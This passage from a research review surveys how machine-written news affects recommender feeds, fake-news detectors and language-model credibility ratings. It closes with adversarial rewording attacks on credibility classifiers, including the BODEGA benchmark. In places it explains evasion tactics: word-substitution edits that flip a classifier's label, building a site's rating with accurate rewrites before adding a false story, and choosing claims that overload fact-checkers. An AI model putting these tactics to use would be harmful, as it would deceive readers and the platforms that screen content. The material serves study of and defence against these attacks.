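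Hu, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Fake News Induces Truth Decay in News Ecosystem*, tested these entry points one after another. They adapted GossipCop, a collection of celebrity news, because it has both fact-checkers' verdicts and records of who spread each story on Twitter, which supplied the readers' histories. They counted each tweet, retweet or comment as an interaction. The adapted dataset has 14,248 real stories, 4,592 fake ones and 46,910 interactions by 5,000 users.

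Two small language models, GPT-4o-mini and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, then generated about 56,000 new versions. Each model paraphrased every real story and produced three versions of every fake one: a paraphrase, a rewrite meant to be more convincing, and a new article based on the title and main content. Annotators checked a sample of 400 and found that all the paraphrases and rewrites, and about nine in ten of the new articles, described the same events as the originals.

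The researchers trained two recommenders from 2019, LSTUR and NRMS, using BERT to represent the text in both. LSTUR models a reader's long-term and recent interests separately. NRMS uses self-attention to weigh the words in an article, and the articles in a reader's history, by how they relate to one another.

In phase 0, everything was human-written. Each test list had ten real and ten fake stories, including one that the user had actually shared or commented on. Real stories took 56.6 per cent of LSTUR's top five places and fake ones 43.4 per cent. Hu and colleagues express this gap as

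advantage of real news = (real share − fake share) / fake share

In phase 1, the researchers added a machine-written version of every story to the test lists and left the histories and training data unchanged. The table shows the advantage of real news in the top five.

| Machine-written fakes in the list | LSTUR | NRMS |
|---|---|---|
| None (phase 0) | +30.6% | +27.4% |
| Llama, paraphrase | +13.5% | +9.4% |
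| Llama, convincing rewrite | −0.8% | −0.6% |
| Llama, new article | +13.7% | +8.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, paraphrase | +16.9% | +13.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, convincing rewrite | +10.7% | +3.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, new article | +23.0% | +26.3% |

Real news lost some of its advantage in all 12 tests. It fell behind only against Llama's convincing rewrites, by less than half a percentage point of the top five places. Machine-written stories, real and fake together, took between 50.4 and 55.3 per cent of those places, compared with 50 per cent under a neutral ranking.

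Part of the drop may come from the longer lists. The top five of 40 stories is a stricter selection than the top five of 20, and in phase 0 the advantage was already smaller nearer the top (37 per cent in LSTUR's top ten, 31 per cent in its top five). But list length can't explain the differences between the machine-written versions, since all of their lists had 40 stories. The convincing rewrites also had an unfair advantage, because the researchers only paraphrased the real stories. They assumed that nobody would use freer methods for true news, given the cost of checking the result. A newsroom that did use them might reverse some of the drop.

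In phase 2, machine-written versions replaced a growing share of the stories in users' histories. As that share rose, real news lost more ground with Llama's rewrites and new articles but gained slightly with GPT-4o-mini's new articles.

Phase 3 also added the machine-written stories to the training data, and the freer methods then weakened the advantage of real news the most. Paraphrased fakes left that advantage roughly stable, but convincing rewrites cut it sharply and sometimes reversed it, and new articles eventually put fake news ahead. This result is the most worrying because operators of real feeds routinely retrain their models.

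### Familiarity and its limits as an explanation

Hu and colleagues call the overall pattern "truth decay" and attribute it to familiarity, much as some search researchers do with source bias. They used BERT to measure each kind of story's perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable. Real stories had lower perplexity than fake ones when humans wrote them, but higher perplexity when a language model did. The perplexity of the machine-written fakes fell as the model was given more freedom.

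The idea that predictable wording determines the ranking fits phase 3 better than phase 1. If it were right, the new articles should have done the most harm in both phases. In phase 1 the convincing rewrites did more harm, and GPT-4o-mini's new articles lowered the advantage in NRMS by only about 1 point. New articles also depart further from the original's content, so they may match a reader's history less well, and this could cancel out a gain from familiar wording. The researchers compared perplexity across groups of stories but didn't vary it separately, so they can't separate these influences.

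Hu and colleagues chose LSTUR and NRMS because these models can stand in for the text-matching part of a feed. A deployed feed may also use an article's age, its publisher's record and other readers' clicks, any of which could outweigh a few points of advantage from wording. The study leaves out moderation and newer recommenders built on large language models. Its users were sharing celebrity gossip, and some of their comments may have been complaints. Yesilyurt (2026) notes in *Google Discover Architecture* that the workings of even one of the largest feeds remain mostly opaque, so outsiders can't easily fill in the missing parts.

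### When clicks become training data

Hu and colleagues set the share of machine-written text by hand in each phase, but in a working feed the ranking also affects that share. If a model ranks machine-written items higher, they get more exposure and more clicks, and the next version of the model learns from those clicks. Researchers have called this feedback loop a source echo chamber.

In *Exploring the Escalation of Source Bias*, Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2024) simulated the feedback loop with Amazon descriptions of health, beauty and sports products. They used four recommenders to predict which product a user would review next; one version of each used BERT and the other RoBERTa. After training on human-written descriptions, the recommenders ranked lists that mixed originals with ChatGPT's rewrites. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the rewrite tended to rank above the original. When asked which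 product they would rather buy, a small panel of the researchers' colleagues showed no consistent preference for either version.

Putting rewrites into users' histories strengthened the preference in all three categories. The researchers then closed the loop with simulated clicks. A simulated user had to notice an item before clicking on it, with a probability that depended on its rank k:

probability of noticing = k^(−η)

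If η is 1, users notice the second item half as often as the first. In the main simulation η was infinite, so users noticed only the top item. After each round, Zhou and colleagues retrained the model on the new clicks and adjusted the share of rewrites in the histories to match. The model's preference for rewrites grew with each round, then levelled off. It emerged even where the model had at first favoured human-written descriptions.

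In one test on health products, the relative difference (the −200 to 200 scale from the search experiments) reached values between −109 and −122. At −120, the machine-written versions have four times the ranking score of the originals. Accuracy also fell by 3 to 16 points of NDCG between the first and twentieth rounds for every recommender in every category. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the excess of machine-written text, but a model that keeps learning from its own top recommendations might deteriorate anyway. The paper doesn't report a loop with only human-written descriptions, which would have separated the two causes.

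### A small worked loop

Invented numbers can show when such a loop grows. Suppose that half the articles in a feed are machine-written and that their wording alone gives them 54 per cent of the exposure. Call the excess over their fair share e, so e starts at 4 points. After each retraining,

next e = 4 + g × (e − d)

Here g is how many points of exposure the retrained model adds for each extra point of clicks, and d is how many points of clicks machine-written articles lose because readers like them less. The table gives the machine-written articles' share of exposure.

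| Round | g = 0.5, d = 0 | g = 1.25, d = 0 | g = 0.5, d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0% | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| 2 | 56.0% | 59.0% | 51.0% |
| 3 | 57.0% | 65.3% | 49.5% |
| 4 | 57.5% | 73.1% | 48.8% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 82.8% | 48.4% |
| Eventually | 58% | 100% | 48% |

If g is below 1, the excess settles at (4 − g × d) / (1 − g). With g at 0.5 and no dislike from readers, the excess settles at 8 points, twice the original preference. It settles higher the closer g is to 1. Enough dislike from readers eliminates or reverses the preference. If g is above 1, the excess never settles at a stable mix, and a small lead grows until one kind of text fills the feed.

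The value of g also determines whether a late repair works. Suppose engineers remove the original 4-point preference after several rounds, and readers don't dislike machine-written text. If g is 0.5, the remaining excess halves at each retraining. If g is 1.25, the excess keeps growing, because the clicks already in the logs are enough to sustain it.

Mixing new clicks with older ones lowers g, and so does showing some articles at random. Users who look only at the top item raise g, because even a tiny difference in score then decides every click. The main simulation by Zhou and colleagues was therefore close to a worst case, although three other models of clicking behaviour gave similar results. The worked example of the loop also leaves out changes in the supply of articles. If writers notice that rewritten text ranks higher, more of them will rewrite, and the machine-written share will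 grow from half to a majority even if the model does not change.

Feedback loops of this general type also occur outside simulations. *Correcting the User Feedback-Loop Bias for Recommendation Systems* (2021) found feedback-loop bias in data from real recommenders, before machine-written text was common. The size of g for machine-written text in a live feed is still unknown.

### Training the preference away

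To stop the growth, Zhou and colleagues had a language model rewrite every item in the training data, whoever had written it. They then penalised the recommender for scoring an item and its rewrite differently:

loss = ranking loss + α × |f(s, i′) − f(s, i)| + β × |f(s′, i) − f(s, i)|

In this formula, f is the score, s is the user's history, i is the item, and a prime marks a rewritten version. The full method has another term that keeps different users' vectors apart. The penalty applies to a preference for either human-written or machine-written text, so it pulls the model towards neutrality. Earlier corrections penalised only a preference for machine-written text, and in a feedback loop they eventually made human-written items dominate.

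On health products with text from several language models, the correction reduced the relative difference from a magnitude of more than 100 to between −8 and +13. When all the machine-written text came from ChatGPT, two of the four recommenders still had a moderate bias towards it, with relative differences of −26 and −29. Accuracy after the loop improved in 8 of 12 cases and never fell by more than 1.7 points. The operator does the rewriting once, before training, and doesn't need a tool to detect machine-written text.

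Testing the method over repeated rounds was unusual. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) notes that most corrections are tested in only a single round of training and testing. But giving the same score to texts with the same meaning does not protect against false content, since a fake story and its rewrite would rank equally high.

### Machine-written posts in real feeds

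There is little evidence from real feeds. Researchers outside a platform can usually count a post's likes but not how often the feed showed it, so a low number of likes may mean that readers disliked the post or that few people saw it.

The two largest comparisons found opposite results. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) compared votes for long human-written and apparently machine-written comments posted in the same community and month, across 51 Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024. The votes differed reliably in 26 of 102 cases, and the machine-written comments did better in 25 of those. The typical gap was modest. In a relationship-advice community that supplied ten of the cases, machine-written comments outscored human ones about 28 percentage points more often than the reverse.

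Another seven cases, some from before ChatGPT existed, came from a forum for teenagers. The researchers found that the early flagged comments there were repetitive and lacked punctuation, so these cases provide little evidence about modern language models. The researchers also call their matching weak, because it ignores topic and the author's popularity.

*Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) compared 16,600 articles on the blogging platform Medium, half of them flagged as machine-written. The flagged articles averaged 69 likes and the others 128. The gap persisted among writers with similar numbers of followers. For those with over 5,000, the averages were 127 and 212. Readers may have liked the flagged articles less, or Medium may have shown them to fewer people.

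Experiments can control who sees which posts, but they take place outside live feeds. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals written by a language model drew slightly more engagement than human ones, by a fifth of a standard deviation. A label can reverse this advantage; Sørensen reports for Copenhagen Business School that people engaged less with identical posts when they were labelled as AI-generated. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) describes an experiment with 680 participants in which AI tools raised engagement but lowered the perceived quality and authenticity of the discussion. The report of that experiment, *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025), shows that the AI was prompted to encourage liking and commenting, which may account for some of the increase.

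There is better evidence that machine-written posts reach people. The detection company Pangram analysed about a million posts that users of its browser extension scrolled past over two months. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* reports that, among longer posts, Pangram classed about 41 per cent on LinkedIn, roughly a third on X and a tenth on Reddit and Substack as fully machine-written. The users had chosen to install a detector, so they may have been avoiding such posts. The figures also can't show whether the feeds favoured machine-written text, because nobody measured its share of all the posts available to these users.

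False news has spread through Google Discover, a recommendation feed on Android phones and in Google's apps. One false story about British driving licences had an estimated 41 million views (Waugh, 2025, *Google promotes fake content to millions on Discover news platform*). The estimate comes from outside tracking tools, and the report doesn't establish that a language model wrote the story. Pangram classified a later story, about free television licences, as fully machine-written. That story was visible to 2.95 million people (Waugh, 2025, *Google promises Discover ‘fix’ as more fake AI stories top rankings*).

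Jean-Marc Manach, a French journalist who tracks such sites, told Waugh that their operators buy expired web addresses and pay for fake clicks to give a new story its first "spark". If so, the operators started the feedback loop themselves, and the stories may have succeeded more because of fake clicks and the addresses' old reputations than because of their wording. Google promised a fix and has since deployed it, according to PYMNTS's *AI Fake News Found Its Perfect Home in Google Discover*.

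### Platform rules for demotion

Platforms differ on whether to penalize content for being AI-generated. Google said in early 2024 that it didn't focus on whether a person or an AI had written a news article, according to 404 Media's *Google News Is Boosting Garbage AI-Generated Articles*. Fortune (2026) reported that Snapchat decided in July 2026 to stop recommending fully AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed.

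LinkedIn's rule for text, announced in May 2026, falls between these two. Members may use AI to help them write, but if LinkedIn considers a post generic, the feed stops recommending it beyond the author's direct connections, who can still see it. The Next Web reports that the targets include engagement bait and formulas such as "it's not X, it's Y", and that the system correctly flagged generic content 94 per cent of the time in early tests. That figure doesn't measure how many original posts LinkedIn wrongly demotes.

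In July LinkedIn added a button labelled "seems like AI slop", which members used more than a million times in two weeks. *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn's 'seems like AI slop' button* (Rogelberg, 2026) also reports that views of posts LinkedIn classed as slop were 40 per cent lower than a few weeks earlier. Because LinkedIn's own classifier determines which posts count as slop, the drop could partly reflect writers learning to avoid the patterns it recognises.

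Demotion interrupts the feedback loop by showing posts to fewer people, so those posts collect fewer clicks for the next model to learn from. This need not reduce a platform's engagement. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) describes a live test on a large video recommender in which showing less potentially objectionable content raised engagement by up to 2 per cent. A report button could also record readers' dislike (d in the worked loop), which ordinary click logs miss. But members can report only what looks machine-written to them, and some will report people who write in clichés.

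## Fake-news detection and credibility scoring

LinkedIn's classifier demotes posts that read like generic machine output, whether or not they are true. A fake-news detector should instead flag false stories and pass true ones, regardless of who or what wrote them. But a detector that uses only the text learns how false stories tended to look in its training data. If that data includes machine-written articles, the detector may also learn to treat signs of machine writing as signs of falsehood.

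The link between style and truth was weak even when people wrote all the news. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) cites a 2018 test in which stylistic features separated hyperpartisan articles from mainstream ones fairly well (F1 score of 0.78) but separated false articles from true ones poorly (0.46). F1, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of a detector's flags that are correct with the share of target articles it catches. Style was apparently a better indicator of the kind of outlet that published a story than of whether the story was true.

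### Four kinds of article

Reputable news organisations also use language models to draft articles, so machine-written news can be true or false, just like human-written news. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 articles, with these results (all numbers are invented):

| Kind of article | Number | Passed as true | Flagged as false | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, true | 800 | 760 | 40 | 95% |
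| Machine-written, true | 50 | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Human-written, false | 100 | 20 | 80 | 80% |
| Machine-written, false | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100% |
| All | 1,000 | 790 | 210 | 90% |

The detector is 90 per cent accurate, but a program that labelled every article true would score 85 per cent. The detector wrongly flags 80 of the 850 true articles, a false positive rate of 9 per cent. The rate is 5 per cent for human-written articles and 80 per cent for machine-written ones. The detector's owner would hardly notice the higher rate, because true machine-written articles make up only a twentieth of the total. If newsrooms used language models to write half of the true articles, the same detector's accuracy would fall to 62 per cent.

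### The first measurements

Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) first stated this problem clearly in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*. They started with two collections of human-written stories that fact-checkers had judged: GossipCop, the celebrity news also used in the recommendation experiments, and PolitiFact, a much smaller set about American politics. They gave ChatGPT the title and description of each fake story and asked it to fabricate a matching article, which produced 4,084 machine-written fakes for GossipCop and 97 for PolitiFact.

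The researchers then trained ten detectors, using large and small versions of five pre-trained models, including BERT and RoBERTa. Half of the fake stories in the training data were machine-written, while all the true ones were human-written. On GossipCop, the detectors caught 98 to 100 per cent of the machine-written fakes but only 56 to 78 per cent of the human-written ones.

Su and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase true stories to test whether the detectors were responding to falsehood or to ChatGPT's writing. The detectors wrongly flagged between 42 and 76 per cent of the paraphrases as fake. The large RoBERTa model did worst, although its overall accuracy was 85 per cent on a test set that contained no machine-written true news. Poor paraphrasing probably wasn't the reason, because when two of the researchers rated a sample for authenticity, the originals scored 4.6 out of 5 and the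 paraphrases 4.5.

Every machine-written article in the training data was false, so a detector could do well in training by treating machine writing as a sign of falsehood. Su and colleagues looked for this shortcut with a simpler detector that used countable features such as punctuation and word length. When they removed the features that best distinguished machine-written fakes from human-written ones, its accuracy fell from 96 to 87 per cent on machine-written fakes and rose from 47 to 54 per cent on human-written fakes. The gap between the two narrowed by about a third, which suggests that those features explain only part of it.

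To fix this, they added paraphrased true stories to the training data. The ten detectors then correctly classified 89 to 95 per cent of the true machine-written stories on GossipCop and caught 6 to 13 percentage points more of the human-written fakes. The paper reports results after this change for only these two kinds of article, so we don't know how it affected the classification of true stories by human journalists.

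### What the training mix teaches

The missing figures appear in a follow-up, *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* (Su, Cardie and Nakov, 2023), which trained the same ten kinds of detector on 15 mixes of GossipCop stories. The table gives the large RoBERTa model's accuracy under six of the mixes.

| True stories in training | Fake stories in training | Human, true | Machine, true | Human, fake | Machine, fake |
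|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 84% | 80% | 78% | 85% |
| Human | Half machine | 81% | 19% | 75% | 100% |
| Human | Machine | 98% | 20% | 12% | 100% |
| Half machine | Human | 76% | 97% | 80% | 20% |
| Half machine | Half machine | 67% | 87% | 84% | 99% |
| Machine | Human | 29% | 95% | 92% | 4% |

Depending on the mix, the same model wrongly flags four-fifths of true machine-written stories or passes nearly all the machine-written fakes. A short calculation explains why. For a detector that can recognise machine writing, the odds that a machine-written article is false are

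odds = odds from other features × (machine-written share of fake training stories / machine-written share of true training stories)

If language models wrote 50 per cent of the fake training stories and 10 per cent of the true ones (invented numbers), machine writing multiplies the odds that a story is false by 5. A story that otherwise looks equally likely to be true or false then has an 83 per cent probability of being false. If the two shares are swapped, the probability is 17 per cent. If they are equal, machine writing is not evidence either way. The retrievers with relevance training learned to score fluent style higher in much the same way.

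When detectors were trained on human-written true stories and fakes that were half machine-written, all ten flagged true machine-written stories too often. Making half of the true training stories machine-written as well largely fixed this, but the share of true human-written stories that each detector passed fell by 7 to 14 percentage points. An operator who adopted this fix would shift some of the false flags from newsrooms that use language models to newsrooms that don't.

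The near-perfect detection of machine-written fakes may also be weak evidence that detectors can judge truth. ChatGPT wrote the fakes from a title and a short description but paraphrased the true stories from complete articles, and the fakes came out shorter. A detector could therefore separate the two by length or by traces of how ChatGPT produced them. Su and colleagues suggest that truth may be easier to judge in machine-written news, but their data can't rule out that the detectors relied on these other cues.

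Training only on human-written stories gave the most even results, and Su and colleagues recommend it when the future mix of articles is unknown. Detectors trained this way did less well on unfamiliar subjects. The large RoBERTa model correctly classified 84 per cent of the true human-written stories about celebrities but only 31 per cent of those about politics, though the political stories were also much longer. Adding machine-written stories to the training data reduced many of these drops in accuracy, so the researchers recommend a mixture for new subjects. It is also getting harder to assemble a collection of recent news written only by humans.

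Operators rarely choose their training mix as deliberately as these experimenters did. Su and colleagues cite a count in which machine-written articles increased by 79 per cent on mainstream news sites and by 342 per cent on misinformation sites between January 2022 and April 2023. These growth rates don't show what share of articles was machine-written, but if misinformation sites adopted language models faster, a detector trained on web articles from that period would probably learn to treat machine writing as a sign of fake news. A detector is likely to treat human writing as the sign instead if an operator trains it on an old archive of debunked stories, nearly all human-written, and fresh articles from newsrooms that use language models. Operators can easily end up with that combination because fact-checkers take time to reach verdicts.

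The make-up of the training data could also explain why researchers disagree about which fakes are harder to catch. *Prompt-Induced Linguistic Fingerprints for LLM-Generated Fake News Detection* (2025) reports that methods designed for human-written fakes do significantly worse on machine-written ones. In the follow-up to the GossipCop experiment, however, eight of the ten detectors trained only on human-written text caught machine-written fakes more often than human-written ones. Those machine-written fakes all came from one 2023 model and one kind of instruction. *Many Ways to Be Fake* (2026) argues that earlier collections don't capture the complexity of fakes made with language models, which may combine several methods and some human editing. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), a survey, also finds a shortage of realistic test collections. The percentages in the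 table are therefore specific to 2023 celebrity news, but the effect of an unbalanced training mix should carry over to newer text as long as a detector can recognise it.

### False stories in a reputable style

A language model can also imitate a particular publisher's style. *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (Wu, Guo and Hooi, 2023) used a language model to rewrite false stories in the style of CNN and true stories in the style of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid. It then tested ten detectors trained for the task and three general language models. The trained detectors' F1 scores fell by 3 to 6 points out of 100 on GossipCop, and by 13 to 32 points on LUN, a collection that labels articles by their publisher. The drop may be larger on LUN because detectors trained on publisher-based labels can score well by learning publishers' styles. The largest fall, 38 points, was for a Llama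 2 model not trained for the task.

These figures show how much the detectors depended on style, but they combine two kinds of error. A score could fall because the detectors accepted false stories written in CNN's style, because they flagged true stories written in tabloid style as false, or both.

Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, tested three small open language models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families on similar rewrites. The models labelled each article as real or fake news without any extra training. On the original articles they were right 59 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the collection. On the most damaging set of rewrites, accuracy fell to between 31 and 41 per cent, which is worse than chance. The models' confidence stayed high, at around 95 per cent on LUN, so a platform that sent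 only uncertain cases to human reviewers would have missed most of these mistakes.

Accuracy depended heavily on which tabloid the true stories imitated. The Llama model's accuracy on LUN was about 37 per cent when they imitated the *National Enquirer*, compared with 59 per cent for *The Sun*. Whether the false stories imitated CNN or *The New York Times* made much less difference. This suggests that a large part of the drop in accuracy came from true stories being wrongly flagged as false.

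Singh and colleagues also tested the models on sets of true and false articles, each set rewritten by GPT-3.5 in a single tone for Wu and colleagues' study. Sensational or emotional rewriting cut accuracy to between 58 and 83 per cent of its original level. Neutral rewriting had little effect on how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy. However, the paper doesn't report results for true and false stories separately, and an average over both could hide a rise in the share of false stories that pass as true. For example, if neutral rewriting took a model from 70 per cent accuracy on both groups to 90 per cent on true stories and 50 per cent on false ones, its average accuracy would still be 70 per cent, but the share of false stories that pass would have risen from 30 to 50 per cent.

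The 2023 follow-up therefore remains the clearest evidence that machine-written fakes can pass as real. In that study, detectors whose training data included machine writing only in true stories caught between 4 and 27 per cent of machine-written fakes. The models in the 2026 study are also far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, which may assess content better and depend less on tone.

Wu and colleagues' own remedy resembles the one for recommenders. During training, the detector sees each article in its original form, in a sober version and in a sensational one, and a penalty applies when its verdicts differ:

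loss = error on the original + average difference between the verdict on the original and the verdicts on the two rewrites

This made detectors more robust to changes of style. But it gives them no information about what happened, so they would still miss a false story that was plausible in every version.

### Checking claims and tracking how stories spread

Some detectors work more like human fact-checkers, picking out a story's main claims, searching for documents about them and judging whether those documents support or contradict the story. If the search works, the verdict doesn't depend on who wrote the story or on its tone. In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026), a language model compared news articles with Google results and labelled each article true, mixed or false. Its labels correlated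 at 0.89 with the majority verdict of three human annotators.

Automated fact-checking is limited by the evidence it can find. A story about an event an hour ago may have no independent documents to check it against, and a missing report doesn't prove that the story is false. Language models also have trouble finding the right documents. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) compared models working from memory, models with web search and models given documents from a curated collection. It found that the models needed the curated documents to check claims reliably, even when they could search the web and reason at length before answering.

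Machine-written text can corrupt the evidence too. If several machine-written pages repeat one source's mistake, they will mislead a detector that counts agreeing documents, just as they would mislead a reader of search results. This can happen by accident or on purpose. *Industrialized Deception* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) warns that coordinated machine-written content can create the appearance of a consensus. It also notes that provenance standards, which attach a signed record of origin to a file, can prove who published a claim but not that the claim is true.

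The effort needed to check articles is another problem. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for machine-written misinformation, scores how well an article imitates professional journalism separately from how hard it is to verify. The verification scale runs from claims anyone could quickly debunk to articles with several claims that each need an expert to check. Generating either kind with a language model costs about the same, so someone who wants to overload human or automatic fact-checkers would choose claims that take experts or restricted data to verify.

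Other detectors use patterns of sharing, such as which accounts posted a story, how quickly it spread and what people replied. Rewriting the story doesn't directly change these patterns, but they take time to form, so they are of little use for a story only minutes old. Wu and colleagues also note earlier attacks that manipulated them with fake engagement and machine-written comments. Language models make such comments easier to produce and more varied, but they don't supply established accounts with real followers. The sharing network should therefore be harder to corrupt than the text of the replies, unless the attacker controls or buys such accounts.

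### Language models as raters of news sources

A platform can rate news outlets instead of checking each story. NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check employ people to do this, using criteria such as accuracy and openness about corrections. Their work is slow, so researchers have tested whether language models can do some of it.

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, gave the homepages of 2,302 English-language outlets to three models, which labelled each outlet reliable or unreliable. The models' labels matched NewsGuard's ratings for 85 to 97 per cent of the outlets NewsGuard rated unreliable. They matched less often for reliable outlets, and GPT-4o mini wrongly labelled a third of those unreliable. When Media Bias/Fact Check gave an outlet medium credibility, two of the models usually labelled it unreliable.

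In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (2023, updated 2025), Yang and Menczer gave nine models only the web addresses of 7,523 sources and asked them to rate each one's credibility from 0 to 1. The average rank correlation with expert ratings was 0.50. The models agreed much more closely with one another, at 0.79, even though three companies had made them. The models seem to share many errors, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a rating is right.

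*News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) found that three open models agreed closely with experts on the credibility of 47 American and German outlets. Most of these outlets were prominent enough to appear in national opinion surveys, so the models' training data probably included a lot about them.

Much of this agreement may come from what the models memorised in training. When Loru and colleagues gave the models only an outlet's address, without its homepage, Gemini's F1 score fell from 0.85 to 0.78 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.79 to 0.77, so the homepage evidently added little. Wenzel Neves and colleagues found that 1.8 per cent of one model's explanations mentioned a media-rating organisation whose data the study was using. Some of the expert ratings may therefore have been in that model's training data, in which case its agreement with the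 experts partly measures recall.

In these studies, the models' ratings of American outlets tilt to the left. Among outlets that NewsGuard considers reliable, all three of Loru and colleagues' models marked down right-leaning ones substantially more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Outlets that barely qualify as reliable could explain part of this difference, since the comparison used NewsGuard's two-way label and not its full scale. But Yang and Menczer also found a liberal tilt in all nine models they tested. In the survey comparison, the models' ratings of American outlets were closest to those of centre-left respondents, while the pattern for German outlets was less consistent. When Yang and Menczer told the models to answer as a Democrat or a Republican, the ratings shifted in favour of outlets on that side, so a hidden instruction could alter a platform's ratings without retraining.

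A language model can't rely on memory to rate a site that appeared last month. Yang and Menczer gave models the option to label a source as unknown. Larger models used it more often, especially for less popular sites, while smaller models were more likely to make up an answer. Prama and Islam, in *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, found the same difference for the country's 20 most popular outlets, so a model can lack information about a source that millions of people read.

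Models can also mistake one organisation's site for another's when the names are similar. Five of the nine models took aldf.com, the site of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which is at aldf.org. The resemblance was a coincidence, but a forger could register a lookalike address on purpose. A model that rates sites from memory might also credit an expired address with its former owner's reputation, as a search engine might because of old links.

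Asking a model more detailed questions about a news outlet doesn't solve the problem if the answers still come from memory. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* bases its questions on professional fact-checkers' criteria. When Eldifrawi and colleagues ran an adapted version of this method on their own data, most of its errors were on new sites.

Their alternative hides the site's name and rates its articles. A language model checks each article's facts against search results and looks for propaganda, political bias and misleading titles. The system combines the results into a rating of low, medium or high, and gives recent articles more weight:

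weight = 1 / (year of the site's newest article − year of this article + 1)

The researchers tested the system on 60 sites, half of them new and half well known but represented only by recent articles. It matched Media Bias/Fact Check's rating for 92 per cent of them, while GPT-5.5, using its own knowledge, matched 56 per cent. The comparison somewhat favoured the new system, which had learned from expert ratings of other sites, whereas GPT-5.5 had received no examples. Even so, the result suggests that a model can rate an unfamiliar site reasonably well if it has articles and evidence.

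The system made its mistakes on sites for which it had few articles. It rated Fox News highly credible based on one accurate article, although the experts rate the network low. For another site, it had one article from 2025 and four from 2016. The formula gives the newest article a weight of 1 and the others 0.1 each, so the newest, which the system misjudged, supplied 71 per cent of the evidence. In an error analysis covering 91 sites, the researchers found no errors on sites with eight or more articles, and they recommend using more than eight. A site could easily reach that number by using a language model to publish dozens of accurate rewrites of other outlets' stories, then add a false story of its own once it had earned a good rating.

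## Rewording that defeats credibility classifiers

Someone whose false story gets flagged can keep rewording and resubmitting it until a version gets through. The style experiments described so far rewrote each article without checking how a detector responded. To simulate an attacker who does check, researchers use software that alters texts in search of adversarial examples.

An attack can change single characters, replace words with near-synonyms or paraphrase whole sentences. A character change might swap a letter for one that looks the same in another alphabet. Replacing one word can be enough to change a classifier's label. In one test, a classifier labelled a sentence beginning "Despite the hysteria of the left" as propaganda with 95 per cent confidence. When the attack software replaced "Despite" with "Given", the classifier labelled the sentence as not propaganda with 55 per cent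 confidence, although the loaded word "hysteria" was still there.

### The BODEGA benchmark

That example comes from Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, who built a benchmark called BODEGA because earlier studies had nearly all used different data, classifiers and attacks. It has four tasks:

- Hyperpartisan news: label a whole article, where the correct answer depends on the political bias of its source.
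- Propaganda: decide whether a single sentence from a news article uses a propaganda technique.
- Fact-checking: decide whether passages from Wikipedia support or refute a one-sentence claim.
- Rumours: decide whether a Twitter thread about a news event started from an unreliable source.

Only the fact-checking task is directly about falsehood, since a partisan article can be accurate and a rumour can turn out to be true.

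The researchers attacked four classifiers on about 400 texts per task. The simplest was a BiLSTM, an older type of neural network, which they trained from scratch. The others were fine-tuned versions of BERT and of two sizes of Gemma, an open language model from Google (the paper has been updated since 2023). The simulated attacker knows the classifier's general design and training data and sees a numerical score for every version of a text it submits. BODEGA sets no limit on these submissions, called queries, but counts them because a real platform might block someone who sent hundreds.

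An attack can fail by leaving the label unchanged or by damaging the text, so the benchmark multiplies three numbers:

BODEGA score = label changed (1 or 0) × similarity of meaning × similarity of characters

A language model trained to compare sentences estimates how similar two texts are in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1. Character similarity is 1 minus the ratio of the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other to the length of the longer text.

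Suppose an attack changes a post's label by editing 8 of its 100 characters (all values here are invented). The character similarity is 0.92. If the similarity of meaning is 0.75, the score is 1 × 0.75 × 0.92 = 0.69. If the label had not changed, the score would be 0. An attack that scored 0.69 on six posts out of ten and failed on the rest would average 0.41. A full paraphrase might keep the meaning better, at 0.85, but have a character similarity of only 0.40, which gives a score of 0.34. The score therefore favours small edits over paraphrases, even when a reader would prefer the paraphrase.

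### Vulnerable tasks and classifiers

The table shows the attack that scored highest in three of the four tasks. It replaces words with ones a language model suggests. The results are averages over the four classifiers.

| Task | Average length | Labels changed | BODEGA score | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 709 words | 90% | 0.56 | 910 |
| Fact-checking | 41 words | 83% | 0.57 | 153 |
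| Propaganda | 24 words | 72% | 0.46 | 76 |
| Rumours | 320 words | 62% | 0.25 | 860 |

Length alone doesn't explain which texts are vulnerable, though Przybyła and colleagues list long texts among the risk factors. A news article repeats its message, so changing a few words can sway the classifier without affecting what readers take away. Rumour threads are also long, yet they were the hardest to attack. Each post in a thread contains its own hint about credibility, so an attacker may have to change many posts. Attacking longer texts did take far more queries in both tasks.

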